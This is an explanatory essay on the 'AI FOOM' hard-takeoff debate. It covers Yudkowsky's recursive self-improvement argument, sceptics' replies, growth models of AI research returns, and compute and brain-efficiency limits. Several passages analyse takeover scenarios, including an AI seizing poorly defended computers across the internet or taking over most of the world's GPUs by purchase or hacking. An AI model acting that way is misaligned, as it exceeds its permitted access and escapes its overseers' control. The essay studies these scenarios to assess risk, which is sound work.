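# The Case Against AI FOOM: The "Contra AI FOOM" Reading List and the LessWrong Debate of 2022–23

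## What the FOOM claim says and who compiled the case against it

FOOM is an informal name for a hard takeoff in artificial intelligence, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond the abilities of all humanity within hours, days or weeks. The rise is centred on one system or project. The word imitates the sound of an explosion. A soft takeoff is the same rise spread over years or decades and over many companies and countries. *AI Takeoff*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the web forum that hosted much of this argument, gives the same timescale for a soft takeoff.

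The claim has two parts, speed and locality. Locality is the degree to which gains stay with one project instead of spreading through the economy. Either part could hold without the other. If thousands of firms traded improvements and reached superhuman AI together in a month, the rise would be fast but not local. One laboratory could also pull ahead of the rest of the world slowly, over thirty years. FOOM requires both speed and locality, so an objector needs to refute only one.

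Much of the interest in the question comes from safety worries. In a soft takeoff, people could watch early systems fail and correct the next ones, but a sudden takeoff would remove that chance. Even the sceptic Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, calls sudden takeoffs the most obviously dangerous scenarios, because humanity might get only one attempt at making the system safe.

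### From Good to Yudkowsky

The idea goes back to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good, which Yudkowsky (2013) quotes at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The passage gives no timescale and doesn't require one machine to keep its lead over all the others.

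Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and a founder of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), supplied both in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson. MIRI later collected the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky's posts *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008) and *Hard Takeoff* (2 December 2008) contain the core of the argument. He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours, and "FOOM" to mean a system so far ahead of everything around it that it could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades.

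Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI's gains in ability make it better at producing further gains. Yudkowsky's example is a program that stores and retrieves its memories with some algorithm X. Somebody asks the program to write a better algorithm than X. This resembles an ordinary programming task, like writing a chess program, except that the program itself runs on X. It can therefore install the better algorithm in its own code and start the next task with a better memory.

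Yudkowsky argued that humans have never had a loop of this kind. The inventions of farming and science supported more inventors and better methods of inquiry, but the inventors still thought with brains that natural selection had built. Several commenters disagreed at the time, pointing out that culture and computers already feed back into the design of better tools and computers. Yudkowsky answered that rewriting one's own thinking algorithms is a different process from inventing agriculture, and that people should at least distinguish the two before arguing over whether they would behave alike.

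### Seed AI and trained networks

In 2008, Yudkowsky imagined what is known as a seed AI, a program written in readable code that understands and rewrites its own source. It would know what each part of its code is for and replace the weak parts while keeping its original goals.

Developers build today's leading models differently. Each is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights, which are set by software rather than written by hand. In a training run, the software feeds the network a vast quantity of data, measures its errors and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. Developers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. Cannell puts the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at perhaps 10^25 FLOP.

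A trained network is a mass of numbers with few labelled parts, and reading them gives little guidance on how to improve it. An AI could still rewrite the ordinary software around the network, such as its instructions and tools. But to improve the network itself, it would probably have to devise a better design or learning method and then pay for another training run, as its developers do. Cannell treats one such run as one step of self-improvement.

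How much this change weakens the FOOM claim depends on what the claim rested on. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger defend MIRI's record but concede that seed AI was probably Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning took over, and that MIRI was slow to see how far deep learning might go. They say MIRI's main point was that a sufficiently capable AI would rapidly leave humans behind, rather than seed AI itself, and they think deep learning has not undermined that conclusion. In their account, MIRI stressed self-improvement because most people then held that machines could never far exceed humans, or that growth would continue as usual even if they did.

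A commenter on their post disputed the history, saying that MIRI's predecessor, the Singularity Institute, had set out to build a seed AI, so the idea was a plan as well as a debating point. The commenter seems to be right about this, and Soares and Bensinger's own concession about the top guess supports it. The broader conclusion may still hold without the design that first suggested it, but anyone who still expects FOOM needs to explain how it would happen in systems that need a training run for each large improvement.

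### Flatline or explode

*Hard Takeoff* contains the argument in its mathematical form. Yudkowsky compares two ways of holding a bond. If the owner spends the interest each year, the total received grows in a straight line:

y = m*t

Here t is time and m is the rate of return. If the owner puts each payment into more bonds, the rate of growth depends on how much has already accumulated:

dy/dt = m*y, so y = e^(m*t)

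The second formula assumes a starting amount of 1. For a $100 bond that pays 10% a year, with interest reinvested continuously, the figures are as follows.

| Years | Total received, interest spent | Total gained, interest reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10.52 |
| 10 | $100 | $172 |
| 50 | $500 | $14,741 |

After one year the difference is small, but after fifty it is nearly thirtyfold. In Yudkowsky's account, natural selection working on brains resembles the first case, because better brains did little to improve selection itself. Human knowledge resembles the second, because knowledge helps people find more knowledge, though their brains stayed roughly constant. A self-improving AI would also use its discoveries to improve its own ability to make them.

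Yudkowsky expected a self-improving system either to flatline or to explode. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be applied to its own code, but it gains perhaps 50% in speed once and then nothing more. EURISKO, an early AI program that modified its own rules of thumb, made some useful changes to itself and then stalled. Yudkowsky saw only a narrow "keyhole" between such failures and FOOM, because for progress to continue at a pace humans would find comfortable, the returns to each improvement would have to diminish at exactly the right rate.

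The bond equation does not establish this. A later commenter on the post pointed out that m can take any value, and that no particular value separates slow growth from fast. A thousandfold rise takes 6.9/m units of time, which is 69 years (a soft takeoff) if m is 0.1 per year, but about a week if m is 1 per day. Yudkowsky did not estimate m. He also did not claim that a real AI would follow the equation, because he thought sudden insights and bottlenecks would make its path impossible to predict numerically.

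Another commenter asked how, in that case, Yudkowsky could rule out a takeoff lasting six months. He replied that it is much harder to predict exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go than to estimate the size of the region it must pass through to hit the Earth. Similarly, the paces that humans would call moderate are a small part of all possible paces, so a process with no reason to keep to human time will probably miss them. The weak point is the assumption that the process has no such reason. As the same commenter pointed out, humans would still be doing much of the research and making the chips in the early stages, which ties the process to human time at least at the start. The keyhole claim is therefore an intuition about how returns behave, and its value depends on measurements and growth models that nobody had in 2008.

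Recursion was Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting FOOM, but he had others. One was a sudden gain in hardware. He imagined an AI whose planned improvements to itself would take fifty years, and which then seizes poorly defended computers across the internet. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would shrink to five. That is still too slow for FOOM, so the rest of the speedup would have to come from each improvement helping the AI make the next. He also expected a jump when an AI understands the theory of AI as well as human researchers do, and another from running advanced thought on chips that switch billions of times a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second.

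By 2013 Yudkowsky was framing the question more carefully, using a nuclear reactor as an analogy. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The first man-made reactor, in Chicago in 1942, ran at k = 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, a rate that slow only because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached the same k on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

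Yudkowsky sorted views of AI in the same way. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 and each round of improvement yields less than the one before. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1 and AI gradually speeds up the growth of the world economy, a view he attributed to Hanson. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest its gains at once, without waiting for new chip factories. The middle case is the soft takeoff, which he had earlier limited to a narrow range of conditions but now presented as a position with its own supporting argument. The comparison also shows that the delay between rounds matters as well as the size of the returns, because it can give people time to shut down an explosion, as Enrico Fermi did in Chicago after twenty-eight minutes.

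### Vinding's reading list

By the late 2010s, well-known books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* had made the case for a hard takeoff, but no book of the same standing had argued against it. Magnus Vinding (2017) writes in *A Contra AI FOOM Reading List* that this is because people who doubt FOOM usually think other subjects matter more, so they write their books about those subjects and give FOOM an essay or a few blog posts. Vinding, who had written about FOOM at length, gathered these pieces on one web page in December 2017 and kept adding to it until November 2023.

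The page lists roughly a hundred entries under nearly forty names. Hanson has 39 of them, including the book of his debate with Yudkowsky, which also gives Yudkowsky's side in his own words. Other entries on growth and economics include "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth", by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, and David Thorstad's "Against the singularity hypothesis". Ramez Naam and François Chollet question whether self-improvement would run away at all. Paul Christiano's "Takeoff speeds" and a study by the research group AI Impacts address how likely a sudden jump is. Eric Drexler describes advanced AI as a collection of services rather than a single agent.

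Not all of the entries bear directly on FOOM, and they do not all oppose the same claim. Judging by their titles, Paul Allen's "The Singularity Isn't Near" and Scott Aaronson's "The Singularity Is Far" are about when the singularity will happen, and a distant takeoff could still be fast. In his best-known entry, Steven Pinker asks why people expect robots to turn on them, which is a question about motives. A few entries disagree with each other. Tim Tyler holds that the intelligence explosion is already happening, while Theodore Modis argues that the singularity cannot happen.

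Vinding does not agree with everything on the list. In Vinding's view, every entry makes at least some good points, but some of Pinker's arguments are bad enough to make scepticism about FOOM look ignorant. Vinding also notes that some of the authors consider a hard takeoff less probable than other outcomes, but not extremely unlikely.

A user called DavidW posted a link to the list on LessWrong on 13 March 2023. LessWrong now includes the post in *Object-Level AI Risk Skepticism*, its index of arguments against the main claims about AI risk. DavidW had not read every entry and expected to disagree with some. The post drew four comments, and two of the commenters had a useful dispute about what the list was meant to oppose.

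One commenter found it hard to see how the sceptics could be right. They imagined a population of artificial software engineers and AI researchers, each as good as a human, building a better generation, which would build the next, and so on. They thought this process would probably level off far above the human level, if it levelled off at all. The other commenter answered that FOOM is a much stronger claim, about literally one AI system improving itself very quickly, and that an "ecosystem" of artificial researchers sounded more like the slow takeoff of Christiano or Hanson. The first replied that such a population would probably start on one company's own computers and spread later, that even a single mind has many interacting parts, and that the real uncertainty was how long the process would take, which they guessed would be weeks.

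If FOOM means a rise centred on one system or project, the first commenter's scenario qualifies provided the population stays inside one company and the rise finishes within weeks. It would not qualify if the population were spread across many competing companies. Requiring literally one system is also stricter than Yudkowsky's usage in 2013, when he chose the word "agency" to cover well-coordinated groups of agents. Whether a scenario counts as FOOM therefore depends less on the number of programs than on who controls them and how quickly others catch up.

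### The LessWrong posts of 2022–23

Three LessWrong users who do not appear on Vinding's list published sceptical posts between late 2022 and April 2023. DragonGod, a pseudonymous master's student in theoretical computer science in Britain, wrote two. "Why I'm Sceptical of Foom", from around the end of 2022, briefly lists objections, chiefly that extra thinking power brings steeply diminishing returns. The longer "Is 'Recursive Self-Improvement' Relevant in the Deep Learning Paradigm?", published on 6 April 2023, argues that seed AI-style self-improvement largely does not apply to trained networks, and that people who expected FOOM because of it should have lowered their confidence more than they had.

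Quintin Pope's "My Objections to 'We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky'" (21 March 2023) responds to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. Pope's second post, "Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn" (11 April), argues that human evolution is not a precedent for the "sharp left turn". This is Soares's name for a moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while its good behaviour fails to keep up.

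Cannell published "Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom" on 24 April 2023 and a second post, a partial rewrite of the first, three days later. In the second post, Cannell defines FOOM more tightly than Yudkowsky does, as a matter of days or hours, and judges a fast FOOM "possible but unlikely". Cannell bases that judgment on engineering arguments about how efficient the brain already is and how much computing power a training run would need.

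## Do the returns to self-improvement diminish?

Yudkowsky's keyhole claim depends on what happens once a self-improving system has made its easiest improvements. If each further improvement takes more work than the last, the system's research ability must improve fast enough to match the rising difficulty. Sceptics have given several reasons to think it would fall behind. Since 2024, researchers have had enough data to attempt an estimate.

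### Evidence from human research

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues from historical evidence, comparing research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad holds that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the people working on them. Artificial researchers would therefore face it too, and even a small decline becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

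The chip example supports a weaker conclusion than Thorstad draws from it. If productivity fell eighteenfold while progress stayed steady, research effort must have risen about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort produced roughly five doublings of output. Ideas did get harder to find, but if the chips had done the research themselves, with ability proportional to their transistor count, that ability would have grown faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. Both sides accept that returns diminish, but they disagree about whether returns diminish faster than the researchers improve.

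François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, went further in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", where he expected every self-improving system to meet bottlenecks. He argued that science is already such a system, because it produces the tools for more science, yet it advances at a roughly constant rate. By his account, physicists made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years. One bottleneck is the increasingly long training that new scientists need.

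Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had written that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, and Yudkowsky gave world GDP as a counterexample. He broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been linear, but blamed bureaucracy and the human brain, which cannot copy its knowledge into a newborn. The GDP example refutes Chollet's general claim, but it is weak evidence for FOOM because the world economy takes around twenty years to double.

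Chollet and DragonGod also used exceptional people as evidence. Chollet observed that people with very high IQs do not take over the world. In "Why I'm Sceptical of Foom", DragonGod suggested that going from average to three standard deviations above average (about one person in 740) adds more ability than the next three standard deviations do. One commenter thought this would be the best argument in the post if it were true and asked for examples, but DragonGod put off giving them. The scale is a problem because standard deviations measure how rare a level of ability is, and equal steps on that scale need not be equal gains in ability.

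Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet, which applies to both versions, is that human brains share one design and vary little in size, so the differences between people reveal little about a mind that runs thousands of times faster. No human could have learned Go alone and then beaten the masters, but the program AlphaGo Zero did so after three days of playing against itself. DragonGod later replied that Go is a narrow field and that general competence in the real world does not seem learnable through the same kind of practice.

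### A model of the feedback loop

In early 2014, the novelist Ramez Naam tried to quantify the difficulty of designing smarter minds in two guest posts for another novelist, Charlie Stross. In his central example, quoted by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself, because the square root of 2 is 1.41, about 70% of 2. The second post, "Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye", starts from the same premise, that a mind of intelligence 2 is probably more than twice as hard to create as a mind of intelligence 1. Hertling (2014) answered in *The singularity is still closer than it appears* that nobody knows the relevant quantities precisely enough to settle the matter.

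The 70% figure is based on the mistaken assumption that a team of intelligence 1 can build only a mind of intelligence 1, although in the example the team has just built a mind of intelligence 2. A designer twice as able as the team should build a mind of intelligence 2 × 1.41, or 2.83. The next would reach 3.36, and the series would level off at 4. Even this ceiling exists only because each designer in the example works for the same length of time and starts from nothing, whereas real researchers build on earlier results and can keep working.

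Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a model in which effort accumulates. The returns to research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount of research labour is proportional to the level of the software, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers on the same computers. Each doubling then needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, and twice as many researchers do it. It therefore takes

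2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. Naam's squared difficulty corresponds to r = 0.5, since doubling the total effort buys only half a doubling of intelligence. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the model gives these results:

| r | First three doublings (months) | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | about 1,000 years |
| 0.9 | 12, 13, 14 | about 14.5 years |
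| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 | about 6.3 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | about 3.3 years |

At r = 2 the intervals shrink so fast that all of them, however many there are, add up to about 41 months.

These figures count against the keyhole claim. When r is below 1, growth slows but never stops, and at r = 0.5 the software improves linearly, as Chollet thought science does. For progress to stop, something else must limit it, such as a best possible design that the system is already close to. An optimising compiler stalls for that reason, having removed all the waste it can detect. Above r = 1, growth accelerates but can take years to become dramatic. Every value of r from 0.9 to 2 gives a thousandfold gain in three to fifteen years, so a moderate pace doesn't require an exact law of diminishing returns.

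The starting speed matters as much as r. For ten doublings to take four weeks, the first would have to take about 4.5 days at r = 1.2, or 8.5 days at r = 2.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds a limit that the equation leaves out. An AI needs time to design, train and test its successor. If this cycle cannot be shorter than some minimum, only a finite number of cycles fit into any period, so growth cannot reach infinity however much each cycle gains. According to the article, progress would plausibly accelerate while machines replace people, settle at a fast exponential rate and finally level off. This limit removes the infinity at 41 months, but FOOM never required infinite growth. How short the shortest cycle could be remains an open question.

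### Estimates of r

Because r compares effort with results, people can estimate it from human research before AI takes that research over. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, did so for several fields. Its central estimates, as Eth and Davidson report them, were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability (SAT) problems. Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant to modern AI, and its likely range was 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch measured effort by counting the researchers who published papers, which misses changes in their average ability. Allowing for improvements that efficiency figures miss, Eth and Davidson guess that r is between 1 and 4.

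In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They start from 1.4 for computer vision and double it, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI. They raise the result to 4 to include improvements made after training, such as better tools. Then they cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing in their scenario, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever larger machines to explore, and to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen by 2030. Each of these adjustments is larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so the estimate is weak evidence about whether the true value is above or below 1. They put the probability of acceleration at only about 60%.

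Their full formula also multiplies the exponent by a factor p, which allows for artificial researchers duplicating each other's work and for the limits of thinking without more experiments. On their median assumptions, p is about 0.3, so with r = 1.2 each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, instead of 89% in the simpler model. The same assumptions imply that researchers who thought a thousand times faster would make progress about 32 times faster, compared with the 50 times Yudkowsky had guessed in his reply to Chollet.

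Much of the speed in their forecast comes from the initial jump when AI replaces the human researchers. They estimate this jump at eightfold, with a range from 2 to 32. They think there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 10% chance of ten years within four months. They don't expect thirty years of progress in one year without a major new approach to AI.

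Work from 2026 has not resolved the uncertainty. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at that level and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes the data as weak and the usual models as misspecified, and proposes targeted experiments.

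Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether the self-improvement loop can already sustain itself. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their calculation, progress would accelerate without extra people or computers if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising.

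*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) suggests one way the returns could be limited at first and increase later. Its model separates the gains from cheaper, more plentiful AI labour from the gains when AI takes over tasks that only humans could do. In the long run, the smaller of the two determines the rate of progress. A company with millions of artificial programmers would still progress slowly if a few essential tasks needed people, and would speed up as AI took over those tasks.

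### The argument from computational complexity

In the April 2023 post, DragonGod tried to derive diminishing returns from mathematics. Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the problem. For most problems the steps grow faster than the size, and for many interesting ones they seem to grow exponentially. When a minimum number of steps has been proven for a problem, it applies to every possible algorithm. For example, any program that sorts n items by comparing pairs needs at least roughly n log n comparisons in the worst case. DragonGod argued that if intelligence is the ability to solve problems, then doubling the computing power must yield less than double the intelligence, and an AI could not change that by rewriting itself.

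Such limits slow progress but don't cap it near the human level. DragonGod agreed, telling a commenter that the argument was about how fast AI would improve, not how far. According to a footnote to the post, however, fast-growing resources could offset the difficulty and still produce a fast takeoff. Another commenter pointed out that, over a short period, many one-off speedups can look as good as a fundamentally better algorithm. For example, SAT solvers work on a problem that is, in the worst case, among the hardest in common use, yet Epoch's estimate of r for them is the highest of the five because practical puzzles are often much easier.

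DragonGod also wrote that an AI cannot improve itself into using algorithms that do not exist. This is true, but although mathematicians have proved the sorting limit, many of the other limits that computer scientists rely on are conjectures, so the algorithms they rule out may exist.

A better algorithm would not necessarily make a hard problem easy either, because growth that is slower than exponential can still be very steep. For example, an algorithm that took 2^√n steps would need about a thousand steps for 100 variables and about 10^30 for 10,000. No one knows whether SAT problems have an algorithm whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. This is the P versus NP question. Even if such an algorithm exists, it would not make intelligence grow in proportion to computing power.

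### Scaling laws and long tasks

DragonGod's other evidence came from scaling laws, which are measured relations between a model's prediction error and the compute, data and parameters used to train it. In a typical law the error L falls as a small power of the compute C:

L ∝ C^(−a)

If error falls as a power of compute with an exponent of 0.05, for example, ten times the compute lowers the error by only about 11%. DragonGod took this as significant evidence against FOOM in trained networks. Thorstad similarly cites a survey in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

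The choice of scale affects such comparisons. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength. A steady rise in rating is therefore also an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and both descriptions are correct.

The LessWrong user janus, whose comments DragonGod printed in the footnotes, objected that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts one small piece of text at a time. Research takes many steps, so small gains per step compound. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. janus added that the laws average over all the training text, so a large gain on a few difficult passages may barely change the average.

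The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that the model never notices and repairs one. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, one of about 693 steps. Ten times fewer errors therefore allow tasks ten times as long, which is a proportional gain rather than an explosive one. The objection does show that useful ability can change greatly while error falls slowly, so scaling laws are a poor guide to how well an AI would do research.

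### Measurements from 2026

Better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given prediction error. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match the error of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months. A scaling law describes how error falls as compute grows with a given method, and a better method shifts the whole curve. An artificial researcher would contribute better methods, so DragonGod's scaling laws are little evidence of how strong that contribution could be.

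AI already does part of the work of AI research and development. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The feedback loop that Yudkowsky described in 2008 therefore exists in some form, though it still includes people. These shares do not measure how much AI speeds up research, and outsiders cannot easily find out because only the companies have much of the data. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching that level.

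FOOM requires much more than a self-sustaining loop. Davidson and Houlden estimate that, at recent rates of progress, it would take roughly six years to get from an AI that can replace a company's researchers to one far better than the best human researcher. Even at the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues calculate, this would take about seven months. Doing it in four weeks would require progress about 78 times faster than the recent rate.

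In the simple model, a loop with r = 1.2 would need about 38 doublings to become 78 times faster, and a loop with r = 2 would need about 13. Six years of progress at Davidson and Houlden's rate of tenfold a year is only about 20 doublings. At the central estimates of r, acceleration alone is therefore too slow for FOOM, and most of the speedup would have to come from the jump when AI takes over the last of the human researchers' work.

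## How computing power and data limit each round of improvement

The growth models focus mostly on researchers and results, while DragonGod's April 2023 post focuses on the machines. Because a trained network cannot repair itself as a seed AI could, DragonGod expected deep-learning systems to improve mainly by training successors. Each successor takes time and money, and DragonGod thought each equal step in ability would cost more than the last.

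Some commenters replied that DragonGod was looking at the wrong code. They compared the weights to compiled code, which programmers rarely edit by hand. In their view, an AI can rewrite the source code: the network's design, the programs that collect its training data, the training procedure, and the program that runs the finished model.

A better program for running the finished model can save computing power the same day, but the other changes need a new training run. For that reason, beren, who reviewed DragonGod's draft, expected training compute to be the main bottleneck for nearly every method of self-improvement.

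### How many training runs fit in a week

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell calculated how quickly an AI could retrain itself if it controlled every suitable chip in the world. Nvidia was then selling a few hundred thousand high-end GPUs a year (the chips that do most AI training), so Cannell put the world's stock at no more than a million:

10^6 GPUs × 10^15 FLOP per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 10^26 FLOP per day

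Cannell used the brain to estimate how much computation human-level training requires. The brain performs roughly 10^14 synaptic operations per second, perhaps equivalent to 10^16 FLOP per second on a GPU, and it learns for about a billion seconds, or 32 years. After allowing for the slower memory of GPUs, Cannell estimated 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. Each further level of ability then requires ten times as much computation as the last.

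This hardware supplies 6 × 10^26 FLOP in a week. If human-level training requires 10^26 FLOP, the next level requires 10^27 and takes nearly twelve days. If human-level training requires 10^24, the next level takes less than three hours and the one after that about 28 hours. Cannell thought perhaps three levels would fit into the week, but the third brings the total to almost thirteen days, so only two fit.

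Cannell considered even this improbable. The AI would need the money or the hacking skill to take over most of the world's GPUs. Only about a tenth were available to rent, and renting all of them would cost over $1 million an hour. The AI would also need a much better design than its competitors, a low cost for human-level training, and a way to train one network across the planet without losing much efficiency. Without efficient planet-wide training, Cannell expected each cycle to take 10 to 100 times longer.

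The world's stock of chips is much larger than it was in 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the chips running at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100 GPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity grew 2.6 times in the year to November 2026, which suggests the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by now. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's speed as about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Together, the chips could perform about 7 × 10^27 operations a day, about 80 times Cannell's figure. Both figures assume the speeds on specification sheets, which real training runs do not reach.

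The table shows how many further levels fit into a week. It includes SpaceX's Colossus 2 at its target size of 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre. The last row assumes that training a human-level AI takes as much compute as training xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Cost of human-level training (FLOP) | World's chips, Cannell's 2023 figure | Colossus 2 at its target size | World's chips, late 2026 |
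|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 10^26 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One data centre can now provide more computing power than Cannell assumed for the whole world, so the 2023 figures are badly out of date. But the extra hardware adds only one or two levels, because each level needs ten times as much computing power as the last. Cannell estimated that each GPT model used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. On that scale, the last column ranges from half a GPT generation to two.

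A project that starts with a large share of the world's chips also has little to gain from seizing the rest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's running chips at the end of 2025, so taking all the others would have given it at most ten times as much computing power, or one level. In his 2008 scenario of an AI seizing computers across the internet, Yudkowsky assumed that the AI started small. If the AI had to stay on one site the size of Colossus 2, reaching the first level beyond Grok 4 would take three weeks.

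Growth in hardware will not necessarily ease this limit. Epoch AI found that the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a little over threefold growth a year. The training compute of leading language models has grown faster, at about fivefold a year. If the first human-level system is trained on the largest machines, the next improvement will still strain them.

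Cannell's calculation, however, holds software fixed. If a better method cuts the compute needed for training tenfold, another level fits into the same time. The calculation also counts only the final run of each cycle, not the experiments needed to find a better design. How tightly compute limits FOOM therefore depends on how much software can improve and how many experiments that takes.

### Is the brain already efficient?

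Yudkowsky expected a great deal of room for improvement on the brain. In a passage Cannell quotes, he estimates that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for its computation, and adds that the brain's software is probably less than 1% efficient. Cannell rounds the energy gap to a factor of a million and argues that no ordinary computer could close it.

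The Landauer limit is the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information, about 0.02 electronvolts (eV) at room temperature. At 10 watts and 10^14 synaptic operations per second, the brain uses about 600,000 eV per operation. A millionfold improvement in energy efficiency would leave roughly 1 eV per operation. That is above the Landauer limit for a single bit, but a synaptic operation involves reading a memory, multiplying, adding and writing the result back. Cannell holds that an ordinary chip needs about 1 eV to handle even one bit reliably.

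In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil disputed Cannell's physics. A computer needs more than 0.02 eV to store a bit reliably, but it can recover much of that energy when it erases the bit. Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. Cannell had estimated about 6,000 eV for an analogue 8-bit multiplication, and DaemonicSigil calculated a minimum of less than 0.32 eV for a digital one. Cannell answered that these savings require reversible computers, which hardly anyone is trying to build, and that his claim had only concerned conventional machines.

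A small prize contest on LessWrong tested the argument further. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* lists four winners, including DaemonicSigil and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. Another winner, spxtr, followed Erdil's suggestion to compare Cannell's minimum energy for sending data along a wire with the figure for a real cable. Cannell's minimum was about 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, but the figure for a commercial coaxial cable was about 0.05. Coaxial cable is conventional technology, so reversible computing does not explain the difference. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it.

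Cannell's case for an efficient brain is therefore better as a description of what engineers can build soon than as a law of physics. But energy efficiency matters less to FOOM than the length of the dispute suggests. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* considered a server that matched a human brain but drew a thousand times as much power, and did not think the difference was important. It would draw about 10 kilowatts, which costs around a dollar an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

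An AI could exploit inefficient hardware within weeks only if it could also replace the hardware that quickly, and new GPUs take months or years to arrive. Yudkowsky's answer was nanotechnology, machines that build with individual molecules. Cannell dismisses this as mostly unrealistic, because living cells already are such machines and brains built from them would take years to train. One commenter who agreed with most of the post expected nanotechnology to matter more eventually, but thought that an AI that needed to act quickly would do better to speed up GPU production.

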